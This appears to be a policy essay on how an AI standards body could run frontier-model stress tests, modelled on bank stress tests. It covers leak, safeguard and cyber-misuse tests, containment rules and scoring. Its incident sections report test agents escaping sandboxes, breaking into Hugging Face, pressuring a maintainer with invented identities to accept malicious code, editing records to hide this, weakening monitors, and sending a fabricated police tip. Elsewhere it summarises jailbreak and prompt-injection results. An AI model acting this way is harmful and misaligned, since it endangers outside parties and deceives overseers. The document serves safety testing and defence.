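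The Board designs each year's scenario under a standing policy that draws on past US recessions. Unemployment in the scenario normally rises by three to five percentage points, or by more if it would otherwise stay below 10%. It therefore has to rise by at least six points from a starting rate of 4%, but only three from 7%. This makes the test harder in good times, when banks are most tempted to take risks. A standards body could similarly set a minimum budget and skill level for the attacker in its test, so that members couldn't weaken the test after a year without incidents.

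The Fed's timing is also worth copying. It has usually taken banks' balance sheets as they stood on 31 December and published the scenario the following February, too late for a bank to change the loans being tested. An AI standards body could publish the attacker's assumed resources well in advance, so that developers know what to defend against, but reveal the targets and tasks only after a developer has frozen the version to be tested. Otherwise the developer could train the model and its filters on the test.

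Banks have complained about secrecy. In December 2024, banking groups sued the Fed for setting the scenarios and its loss models without public comment, which they said made capital requirements volatile. In October 2025, the Fed proposed publishing the models and taking comments on the scenarios. Opponents worry that banks will then arrange their business to pass the test.

Events have also shown that the scenarios can be too mild or can miss an important risk. In February 2020, the Fed published one in which unemployment peaked at 10%. By April, the pandemic had pushed actual unemployment above 14%. Banks coped, partly because the government gave households and businesses so much support. Then, in March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed after rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds. It wasn't yet due to take the stress test, but the test might not have helped, because the main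 scenarios of the preceding years had combined a recession with low interest rates. To expose the problem, the Fed would have needed a scenario with rising rates rather than a deeper recession.

An AI standards body could make the same mistake by testing against increasingly well-funded hackers when the real danger is an employee with an account that has no filters. It needs several scenarios that differ in kind as well as severity.

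### Three questions that need different tests

For each scenario, testers must also decide which part of the developer's protection to test. A capability test measures what the model can do with its safeguards off, a safeguard test measures how well those safeguards work, and a leak test measures what happens if someone gets the weights.

| Test | What the testers get | What a bad result calls for |
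|---|---|---|
| Capability | A version with no refusals or filters | Strong safeguards before release |
| Safeguard | The product as customers use it | Better safeguards or fewer users |
| Leak | The weights, with time and money to modify them | Stronger protection of the weights, or a decision not to publish them |

Testing only the finished product can make a dangerous model look harmless. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss written questions about biological threats, and it scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training that removed its refusals and made it better at biology, it scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%.

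A capability test can't show whether the safeguards are good enough, so members of the Frontier Model Forum typically test capability first and then assess the safeguards of models that cross a threshold. This saves effort on weak models, but if a poor capability test puts a dangerous model below the threshold, nobody will examine its safeguards closely.

Asking whether experts can break a model's safeguards is a poor test because, so far, they always can. The UK AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. But for some kinds of malicious request, one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other. A test specification that limits the attackers' hours could distinguish those two models, whereas both would fail if attackers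 had unlimited time.

A leak test has to assume that the filters are gone and that the developer can't monitor the model or take it back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too eager to please. It could not withdraw the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people were downloading it more than three million times a month.

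Safeguards inside the weights don't solve this, because attackers can train the model further. Casper and colleagues think that someone with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only make this harder. At present it may not be very hard. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Removing that knowledge from the training data is harder to undo, although the model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it later.

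A leak test also needs more than one attacker. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and share the result for unskilled people to download. Testing novices on the original weights would miss this, so the testers should have experts modify the model before giving it to novices.

The developer of a closed model has to weigh the result of a leak test against the chance of theft. An open-weight developer has already decided to give everyone the weights, so it can't cite good security to discount a bad result.

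### OpenAI's worst-case study

Wallace and colleagues made the best-known attempt at a leak test. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, they tried to find out how dangerous someone could make the model in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a technically expert attacker who could gather specialist data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The last condition matters because an attacker who could build such a model would have little use for gpt-oss.

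OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss further, as a malicious actor might, then compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High capability level in both biology and cybersecurity.

In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. It generally did somewhat better than other open-weight models, though another open model usually scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Every model, including o3, scored zero on the practice networks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

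The comparison was flawed because the researchers gave the malicious training only to gpt-oss. This probably overstated how much danger gpt-oss added, since similar training would have made the other open-weight models more dangerous too. Other limitations could have made the conclusion too reassuring. The researchers used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a real attacker might have got more out of the model. Most of the tests also used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and some results were noisy.

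Wallace and colleagues also warned against relying only on comparisons with existing models. A series of releases, each slightly more dangerous than the last, could eventually reach a high level of risk without any single release standing out. An industry test therefore needs a fixed limit on risk as well as a comparison.

The cybersecurity results are now mainly of historical interest. By late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra was completing every run on AISI's hardest practice network. Astra is a closed model, but open-weight models have been only months behind.

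No developer seems to have published a comparable measurement in 2026. The closest successor is a framework that the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November. In it, Tse and colleagues consider worst-case testing under malicious modification necessary before releasing frontier weights, and want developers to retest when training data, tools or the form of release changes materially. They also argue for lower danger thresholds for open-weight models, because every kind of attacker gets access at once and the developer can't withdraw it.

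Z.AI staged the release of its GLM-5.3 model along these lines. It had vetted security partners examine the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. But the framework contains no new measurements, so outsiders can't use it to repeat what OpenAI did on a stronger model.

### A specification for a cyber-misuse test

The table gives a hypothetical specification for a safeguard test against a ransomware gang. All the figures are invented.

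| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Aim | Get into a simulated hospital group's network from outside and lock its patient records and backups for ransom |
| Staff | Five people: two with five years' experience of testing network security, two programmers and an organiser |
| Money | $250,000 in total, of which at most $100,000 goes on using the model |
| Time | 60 days, with at most 14 of them inside the network |
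| Access | The public interface, through up to 40 paid accounts that pass the normal identity checks |
| Other AI | Any open-weight model available on the first day of the test, including versions without safeguards |
| Attempts | 20 attempts at the full attack. The attackers lose the remaining attempts if the defenders detect them three times |

The 14-day limit has some basis in real attacks. According to Zhang, the security company Mandiant found that intruders in 2025 typically spent 14 days inside a network before anyone detected them. About 39% stayed for more than a month, though, so a longer limit would also be defensible.

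The limit on attempts can greatly change the result of a test. A typical successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest practice network cost $168, so $100,000 would pay for almost 600 runs. If each run had an independent 1% chance of success, 20 attempts would give the gang an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, while 600 would make success almost certain. The same model with the same safeguards could therefore look fairly safe or very unsafe depending on the limit, which most company policies don't mention.

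The right number of attempts to allow depends on the attackers' aim. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. They thought this might be practical for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden in a live network. A hospital's defenders would notice hundreds of clumsy break-in attempts, so the ransomware test has a low limit. A test of finding flaws in downloaded software should allow many more attempts.

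Testers can reuse the specification by changing the access row. For a capability test, the developer gives the same five people a version of the model without refusals or filters. For an insider test, one of them gets an employee's account. For a leak test, a more expert team first gets the weights, $1 million and three months to modify them, then gives the modified model to the five. If the five succeed only in the leak test, the developer should spend its money on protecting the weights, but better server security won't help if they succeed through the public interface.

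The testers should also run the exercise with a similar gang that has every other resource in the table but not the model. Otherwise, they could attribute a break-in to the model when five skilled people would have managed it with free software.

### How severe the scenario should be

A weaker attacker is sometimes a better one to test against than the most powerful, because the model may help the weaker one more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises a state agency's chance of breaking into a network from 90% to 92%, and a criminal gang's from 5% to 35%. The agency is still more dangerous, but the model makes far more difference to the gang. Google DeepMind's policy, as Zhang quotes it, includes a similar assumption about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, that actors with low to medium resources will gain the most.

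Security against theft of the weights has to be tested against a different attacker. The same Google DeepMind policy describes those actors as unlikely to steal a model, so a company that tests its safeguards against a small gang may still need security that can withstand a state.

People who want severe scenarios have good reasons. A developer that passes a mild test can truthfully advertise the pass, and customers may not read the specification. Testers have also often set limits that were too low. Zhang cites AISI research in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when they could generate more text, which suggests that earlier tests with low limits underestimated what attackers could do. Real attackers will also keep improving after the body has set the scenario's numbers. The pandemic overtook the Fed's scenario within two months, and AI is changing faster than the economy usually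 does.

The case against very severe scenarios is that they don't separate good models from bad ones if every developer fails. A company that has spent a year improving its safeguards then gets the same result as one that has done nothing. Members of a voluntary body would probably ignore the test or leave. Tests of severe scenarios can also be inconclusive. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing it couldn't confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. That finding is useful, but a standards body can't use it to judge whether Anthropic's safeguards are better than anyone else's.

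A standards body can avoid much of this dispute by testing at several levels. These figures are also invented.

| | Mild | Main | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Money | $25,000 | $250,000 | $2.5 million |
| Time | 2 weeks | 60 days | 6 months |

Only the main level would decide whether a developer passes. The mild level would catch careless work cheaply, and a developer that failed it could skip the expensive levels until it had fixed the problem. The severe level would show how much margin remained, and it wouldn't matter if everyone failed it at first. If several developers started to pass it, or real criminals started to resemble the attackers in the severe level, the body would have evidence for making the main level harder.

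This costs more than a single test, and members would still argue about where to set the main level, because only that level has consequences. The Government Accountability Office's criticism of the NRC suggests a way to handle that argument. People with no stake in any developer should first write down what capabilities attackers could plausibly have, using evidence from police, insurers and intelligence agencies. Developers should then comment, in a separate document, on what they can defend against. If the body decides not to require defenses against all the plausible capabilities, it should publish the gap and say who is responsible for covering it.

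## Running a stress test

Once a standards body has described the attacker, testers have to imitate it. Banks have run tests like this since 2014, when the Bank of England launched CBEST, a scheme in which hired hackers attack a bank's live systems as criminals or foreign spies would. The European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common procedure for financial authorities across the EU. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms selected by authorities to undergo these tests, normally at least every three years.

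### How banks run the test

People in finance call this threat-led penetration testing, because research on real attackers determines what the hackers try. The three schemes divide the work among much the same groups, and an AI standards body could copy this division.

| Group | In a bank test | In a frontier AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A central bank or supervisor that agrees the scope and follows the test | The standards body |
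| Control team | A few bank employees who know about the test and can stop it | A few of the developer's employees |
| Threat researchers | Specialists who study who would attack this bank, and how | The people who write the adversary specification |
| Attackers | Hired hackers | The testers and the model they use |
| Defenders | The bank's security staff, who don't know about the test | The staff who watch customer accounts for misuse |

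To prepare for a DORA test, the bank forms its control team, hires the specialists and agrees with the authority which critical services the hackers may attack. The threat researchers then propose scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. If the hackers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working staff account, so they can still test the inner defences.

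Afterwards the defenders learn what happened, and both sides review the attack together. The bank writes a repair plan. The authority confirms in writing that the test followed the rules, but it doesn't certify that the bank is secure.

Keeping the defenders uninformed would be just as useful in an AI test. The ransomware test in the previous section gives the attackers up to 40 paid accounts. If the developer's staff knew which accounts belonged to the test, they would watch those accounts more closely than they watch the accounts of real criminals.

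The bank schemes offer less help with controlling the attackers. Hired hackers know the limits of the exercise and stop when the control team phones them. In an AI test, the model does much of the attacking, and testers can't count on it to stay within those limits or stop when told to.

### Fixing the scope and rules

The testers and the developer have to agree on the model version, the scenarios, the dates and who can stop the test. Time is likely to cause the most trouble, because the ransomware gang has 60 days, while Hassabis's proposed review would give testers at most 30 before a release.

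Testers can save time by starting with quick tests. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, testers spend one to two weeks on a closer manual examination. They move on to full expert red-teaming, which can take several more weeks, only if there is a large jump in capability or the manual results are also worrying.

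A model could do badly on the automated tests for a trivial reason, and experts would then never test it. AISI considers it an open question how well the cheaper tiers predict the results of the expensive ones. A standard could therefore require the full test for every new generation of models, and use the quick tests only to decide whether a smaller update needs one.

Testers could also start on an unfinished version of the model, then take the attacks that came closest to succeeding and repeat them on the final version. This could save weeks, but the last stage of training might add an ability the early version lacked. The rules should specify how much of the test to repeat, or the developer will have an incentive to keep the second round short.

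### Choosing and clearing the testers

The testers could be the developer's own staff, a hired company or a government institute. Developers know their models best but have the most to lose from a bad result. DORA deals with this by letting some financial firms use their own testers, with regulatory approval, but requiring outside testers for every third test. The largest eurozone banks must always use outside testers.

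Outsiders who test AI need an unusual mix of skills. Britain's AISI has roughly 100 employees, including weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a New York Times article. The institute has £360 million (about $480 million) of government money, while its US counterpart was due to receive about $10 million this year. An industry body that relied on government testers would get much more help in Britain than in the US.

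Some testers will need security clearance, because a biological test can produce instructions that nobody should circulate. It is better to split the work so that only a few people see the most sensitive results. Clearing everyone would take longer and shrink the pool of testers, especially for a body with foreign members.

Even well-qualified testers can lose access. AISI tests models under voluntary agreements. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that in September 2026 AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The article also cites reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. By October, AISI was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A contract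 would prevent a developer from withdrawing access on its own, but probably wouldn't overcome an objection from the developer's government.

### Securing access

Testers need the model with its safeguards off for a capability test and on for a safeguard test. They should also get the developer's internal models, because those can do harm before release. In both tests they need the full logs and, where the developer has it, the model's written reasoning.

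Poor access can lead testers to underestimate or overestimate a model. Refusals can hide what a model can do, as they did with gpt-oss. If testers see only the final result, they may credit the model with breaking into a network when it actually found the answer in a badly hidden file.

Some developers already give testers more access than an ordinary customer has. In October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI reported working voluntarily with AISI and CAISI to strengthen their safeguards. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* links this work to AISI's earlier account of "deep system access". Knowing how the filters work saves testers weeks of guessing. It also gives them an advantage that the ransomware gang wouldn't have, so they should report which attacks depended on inside knowledge.

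If a developer sent its model's weights to five testing organisations, there would be five more places to protect against theft. For a leak test, the testers should instead retrain and run the model on the developer's isolated servers, without being able to copy it. The developer could watch their work and adjust the model, so the standard should limit who can see the testing logs until the test is over.

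### Bringing out the model's full ability

AISI's testers bring out a model's ability by rewording the instructions, adjusting the settings, training the model further for the task, and getting around its safeguards. They also build "scaffolding", software that lets the model use tools, manage files and try again after a mistake. The effort should match the attacker described in the specification. For a novice attacker, AISI suggests taking the prompts from recordings of real novices.

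Testers can underestimate a model by stopping too early, and AISI has found that limits on computing power change how fast frontier models seem to improve. Testers can also overestimate a model by practising on the test. If they spend a month improving their scaffolding on the hospital network they later use for scoring, the model may do worse on any other network. They therefore need separate tasks for practice and scoring.

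AISI's cyber ranges are an example of a realistic capability test. Each range is a simulated computer network on which an agent must complete a long attack, such as reaching protected data, without human guidance. On one range with a 32-step attack, Claude Mythos Preview completed every step in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10 in May.

A long attack is informative because small improvements add up. If every step had the same independent chance of success, an agent would need to succeed at about 96.3% of steps to finish 30% of its attempts, and at about 98.4% to finish 60%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would double the number of successful attacks, though it might look trivial in a test of separate skills. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so their overall success depends less strictly on their success rate per step. Ten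 attempts is also a small sample, so two equally good versions would quite often differ by three successes.

The network also has to resemble the target in the specification. If nobody is defending the range, an agent can act conspicuously without being caught. The ransomware test ends after three detections, so it needs people or software looking for intruders.

### Testing the safeguards

AISI distinguishes two ways for experts to probe a model. They can ask for help with a fixed series of steps in, for example, a particular crime, or they can start with a goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far they get. Fixed steps make it easier to compare two companies' safeguards. Open-ended goals are more likely to reveal problems the test's designers didn't think of, but two skilled testers could get quite different results. A standard could base the pass mark on fixed steps and also give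 testers some time to pursue open-ended goals.

AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of a new ChatGPT model, according to the New York Times article. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing who did the work and what tools they used. A task that takes some of the world's best specialists six hours might take a small gang months, or only a few minutes if somebody published the method. The testers should therefore record the effort needed both to find a weakness and to reuse it.

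Expert testing is expensive, and AISI said in 2024 that it usually ran each scenario only once. One run can reveal a weakness in a safeguard, but if the attack fails, that is little evidence that the safeguard works.

A stress test can also easily leave out some of the safeguards. Developers often give testers special accounts that skip the usual identity checks and aren't suspended for suspicious behaviour. These accounts make sense for testing the filters, but a criminal would also have to get past the identity checks and avoid suspension. In the ransomware test, the attackers should open ordinary accounts and lose them if the developer's staff notice what they are doing.

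### Keeping records

A test needs complete records of what the model did and of the exact settings, in case somebody discovers months later that part of the setup was wrong. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that companies buying a test should ask whether the tester could then identify the affected runs. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to search more than 141,000 past runs to find out whether its models had reached real systems. It found three cases, and could do so only because it had kept the logs.

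Shared software makes the records easier to reuse. AISI publishes Inspect, a free toolkit that runs repeatable tests and keeps detailed logs, and the evaluators METR and Apollo Research both build on it. Another organisation can then rerun a disputed test without rebuilding the original software.

The agent mustn't be able to alter the records. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga notes that agents have weakened their own monitors. He recommends relying on logs from the systems an agent acts on, and treating the agent's own account only as a claim. In the ransomware test, the hospital network's logs should therefore go to a separate machine that the agent can't reach.

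### Reporting, repairing and retesting

The testers have to decide who sees which results. The three levels that Nguyen and colleagues proposed would work for the ransomware test like this:

| Reader | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| Public | The model version, the attacker's resources, the number of successful attempts, and whether the developer passed |
| Company | The full records, the weaknesses the testers found, and a deadline for repairs |
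| Cleared officials | Details that would help somebody carry out a real attack |

The US cybersecurity agency CISA does something similar after its red teams test critical infrastructure. In a case that Executive Gov describes, CISA gave each of two organisations a detailed report on its own weaknesses, then worked with both on a public advisory with lessons for others. If a test finds a flaw in third-party software, the software's maker also needs to know.

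Companies will want to keep embarrassing details out of the public report, and they can often claim, sometimes correctly, that publication would help attackers. The standards body could set the report's headings in advance, so that a company could ask to withhold a particular detail but not the result.

AISI shares its findings with the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. The easiest fix is to block the exact requests the testers used, which may leave the underlying weakness in place. A retest should therefore include the original attacks, reworded versions and new attacks the developer hasn't seen. It should also repeat part of the reliability test, because a developer can make a model safer against attackers by having it refuse many more requests, including ordinary ones.

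A joint review like the one in the bank tests would also help here. The developer's staff and the testers could go through each successful attempt and look for points where someone could have noticed it. They might find that an alert went out on the second day and nobody read it. Retraining the model would then be the wrong fix.

### When the test itself causes harm

A stress test of a powerful agent can hurt people who never agreed to take part. This happened several times in 2026, for different reasons.

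In July, OpenAI was internally testing AI agents' hacking ability in an isolated environment. The agents used a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the environment with code packages to get onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's live systems. METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. SC Media reports that Hugging Face recovered records of roughly 17,600 agent actions. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* reports that the agents were apparently looking for information that would help them solve or get around the test, and that Hugging Face found no changes to its public models or datasets.

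In other cases, the model didn't need to escape because the test environment was already connected to the internet by mistake. In an exercise that the testing company Irregular ran for OpenAI, the model was told it was offline. The made-up name of the target happened to match a real web address, so the model attacked a real site. In one of Anthropic's three cases, a model published a malicious software package to a public registry, and real computers downloaded and ran it. At least two of the organisations affected by Anthropic's models hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

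Irregular later traced its customers' public disclosures to a single fault in one test scenario. If a standards body accredited only two or three testing companies, one company's mistake could likewise affect tests of several competing developers' models.

Less public detail is available about Meta and Google. Meta disclosed incidents involving its coding model, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. The TechRadar article says Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini in May. It counts roughly 30 disclosures of unauthorised actions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The author's own tally is over 80, but he works for a security company and the article doesn't list the cases.

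#### AISI's own incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) is the fullest published account of a test going wrong. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. It had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19. It misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). These percentages aren't reliable estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because one agent left messages and accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used.

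In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

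AISI contained the incident within about an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the activity had begun on 25 July. The test itself was not monitored as it ran, so the alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through an anonymity network.

The agents behaved this way partly because a mistake in AISI's instructions led some of them to believe, wrongly, that the task couldn't be solved within the rules. Nobody had told them not to deceive people or how they were allowed to use the internet. This makes the behaviour less surprising, but some agents acted the same way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI can't be sure when the agents understood that the people and systems were real.

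### Containment requirements for a standard

After the incidents, several government agencies published advice on containment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) warns against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. The October practices from NIST and two other US agencies tell operators to expect agents to often find and exploit setup mistakes, National Law Review reports. All of this advice is voluntary. AISI says it wants to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, rather than impose requirements itself.

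A standards body could turn the advice into clauses. The table combines the agencies' recommendations with some checks that an auditor could make.

| Requirement | What went wrong in 2026 | Auditor's check |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access unless the testers justify it in writing, and then only to approved addresses | Environments that operators thought were offline had a connection | Try to reach an unapproved address from inside, just before the test |
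| Skilled attackers probe every service the agents can use | OpenAI's agents got out through package software | Read the attackers' report and confirm the repairs |
| Live monitoring stops a run automatically | AISI's agents were active for up to three days before the alert | Have a harmless program break a rule, and time the halt |
| Written limits on what the agents may do, and proof that a person can finish the task within them | Some of AISI's agents thought their task had no permitted solution | Read the instructions and the record of the person's solution |
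| New machines and passwords for every run | AISI's agents reused accounts that others had left behind | Search a new run for anything from an earlier one |
| Prompt notice to outsiders whom the test affects | Some outsiders heard months later | Compare the dates of discovery and notice |

The clause on approved addresses needs more detail. If the list included GitHub so that agents could download tools, the agents could also post messages or submit malicious code there. New machines wouldn't have prevented AISI's agents from sharing accounts, because the accounts were on a public website. The gateway should therefore allow downloads but block anything that creates an account, sends a message or uploads a file. It would be safer still to copy the necessary tools into the environment beforehand and keep it disconnected.

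The halt has to be automatic because people may be too slow. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a NIST workshop warned that failures involving agents could unfold faster than human responders can react. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the US practices also call for shutdown policies that cover failures of the monitoring itself, and for "canaries", harmless markers that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. An automatic halt will sometimes interrupt a run in which nothing is wrong, but losing a few hundred dollars and some time is minor compared with breaking into another company.

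According to the TechRadar article, the US practices leave a gap in notifying outsiders because they address organisations that train or test agents, not those the agents attack. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. In another case, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia, and nobody detected it for 72 days. A notification deadline alone wouldn't have helped the police, since it normally starts when the company discovers the problem. The standard also needs a deadline for checking the records, perhaps a week after each test.

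The main objection to strict containment is that it makes a test less realistic. A real attacker has internet access, so testers who block it may underestimate what the model can do. Diario TI reports on a proposal to increase access in stages. Agents would start on simulated networks with fake targets, then move to a monitored environment with approved destinations and decoy data. They would reach outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of permitted destinations and human approval for sensitive actions.

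Most tests probably don't need to go beyond the simulated stage. In September, AISI observed GPT-6 Astra carrying out much the same kind of attack on open-source software with every outside system and person simulated. Good simulations take work to build, and a model may detect that it is in one. But if testers need to know whether a model will deceive the maintainer of a software project, they can hire someone to play the maintainer.

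These requirements should apply to independent testers and government institutes as well as developers, since Irregular and AISI also made mistakes. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and was resuming most of its work. That took about two months, which is a long time when new models arrive every few weeks. A standards body therefore needs at least two qualified testing organisations with separate equipment, so one can continue if the other has to stop.

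## Scoring a stress test and judging what it missed

Testers make many attempts during a stress test, and usually most of them fail. The simplest score is the share that succeed, but this average is a poor guide to security because an attacker can keep trying until something works.

### Many attempts at a small chance

Suppose each attempt to get past a safeguard succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

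1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a safeguard that fails once in 10,000 attempts, the formula gives these results:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

An attacker who uses a script to make 100,000 attempts will almost certainly get past a safeguard that blocks 99.99% of them. If the developer improved the safeguard so that it let through a tenth as many attempts, the chance in the last row would fall to 63%, but making a million attempts would raise it to near certainty again. Better safeguards therefore raise the attacker's costs without making success impossible. That can still help a lot if the attacker has little money, or if the developer suspends accounts that send thousands of forbidden requests.

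Real attempts usually aren't independent. Someone who keeps sending the same refused request may never get a different answer, in which case the formula overstates the danger. A skilled attacker will often do better than the formula predicts, because they learn something from each refusal about what to try next.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco measured this effect on 15 closed models. Attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with a single message and 73% when the attacker could continue the conversation. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from a few per cent to nearly 25%. Attacks on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite succeeded less often in conversations than with single messages, and its conversation rate of about 8% was the lowest of any model tested. A ranking based on single messages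 would have put these models in the wrong order. Attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88% of the time with its reasoning mode off and about half as often with it on.

Averaging over different kinds of attack hides more. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes 21 attack scenarios, each run 50 times against a small open-weight OpenAI model. The attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% of the time in nine, including three where they never succeeded. A criminal who can choose between methods will choose from the seven that succeeded most often.

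### The 2025 red-teaming competition

The best public evidence on what persistent attackers can do comes from a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025, with AISI among the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking AI agents, built on 22 frontier models, in 44 simulated settings. In one setting, attackers tried to make a shopping agent buy a gun, although the agent had been given information that its user was 14. Attackers could talk to an agent directly or use indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in something the agent would read, such as a web page or an email.

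The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Counted by session, the success rate was 12.7% overall, 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for hidden instructions. But the participants succeeded at least once against every model on every kind of forbidden behaviour they tested.

The organisers then collected 4,700 of the strongest attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours after a single attack per behaviour, and most reached close to 100% after ten.

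Attacks that beat the most robust models also tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. A standards body should therefore try each successful attack on its other members' models. It also shouldn't assume that a more capable model is harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' robustness in the competition with their scores on a science benchmark, and the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

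The competition's models are old now, and the best current ones appear much harder to break. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, measures how often hidden instructions compromise an agent within 15 attacks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rate was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates depend on the limit of 15 attacks, so a published score should always include the number of attempts. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 1,000 attacks on Gemini 4 Argon would succeed about 79% of the time. The true figure would be lower if the model's failures come from a few weak spots.

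### Choosing a scoring rule

A standards body has three main alternatives to an average.

| Rule | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Whether the result stays within a limit set in advance | Hides how close the result was |
| Worst result | The most damaging thing any tester achieved | Gets worse the longer testers look |
| Effort to break | The expert time or money the first success took | Depends on the testers, and drops sharply once a method is public |

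A body that attaches consequences to a test eventually has to decide whether a model passed or failed. Experts can still break every model's safeguards, so the passing threshold has to be based on what a particular attacker can do with particular resources.

The worst result is closest to what an attacker cares about, but it penalises developers who allow thorough testing. A company that gives testers 1,000 hours will probably look worse than one that gives them ten, so every developer should get the same testing budget. Someone also has to decide which of two bad results is worse. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a way to do this for jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the Forum rates each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four things:

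- how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of cyberattack it works for
- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to find

The first rating matters most and limits the effect of the others. This could help developers decide what to repair first. But the rating depends on a comparison with the tools that exist at the time, so the same jailbreak could be rated lower in 2028 without becoming less harmful. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on this version.

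#### Expert time and money

Testers can compare models by the effort needed to break them, even when they break every one. The 40-fold gap that AISI found between two models was in the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many kinds of malicious request. It took 10 minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second. These figures come from AISI's December 2025 trends report, and its list of publications showed no second edition in late November 2026.

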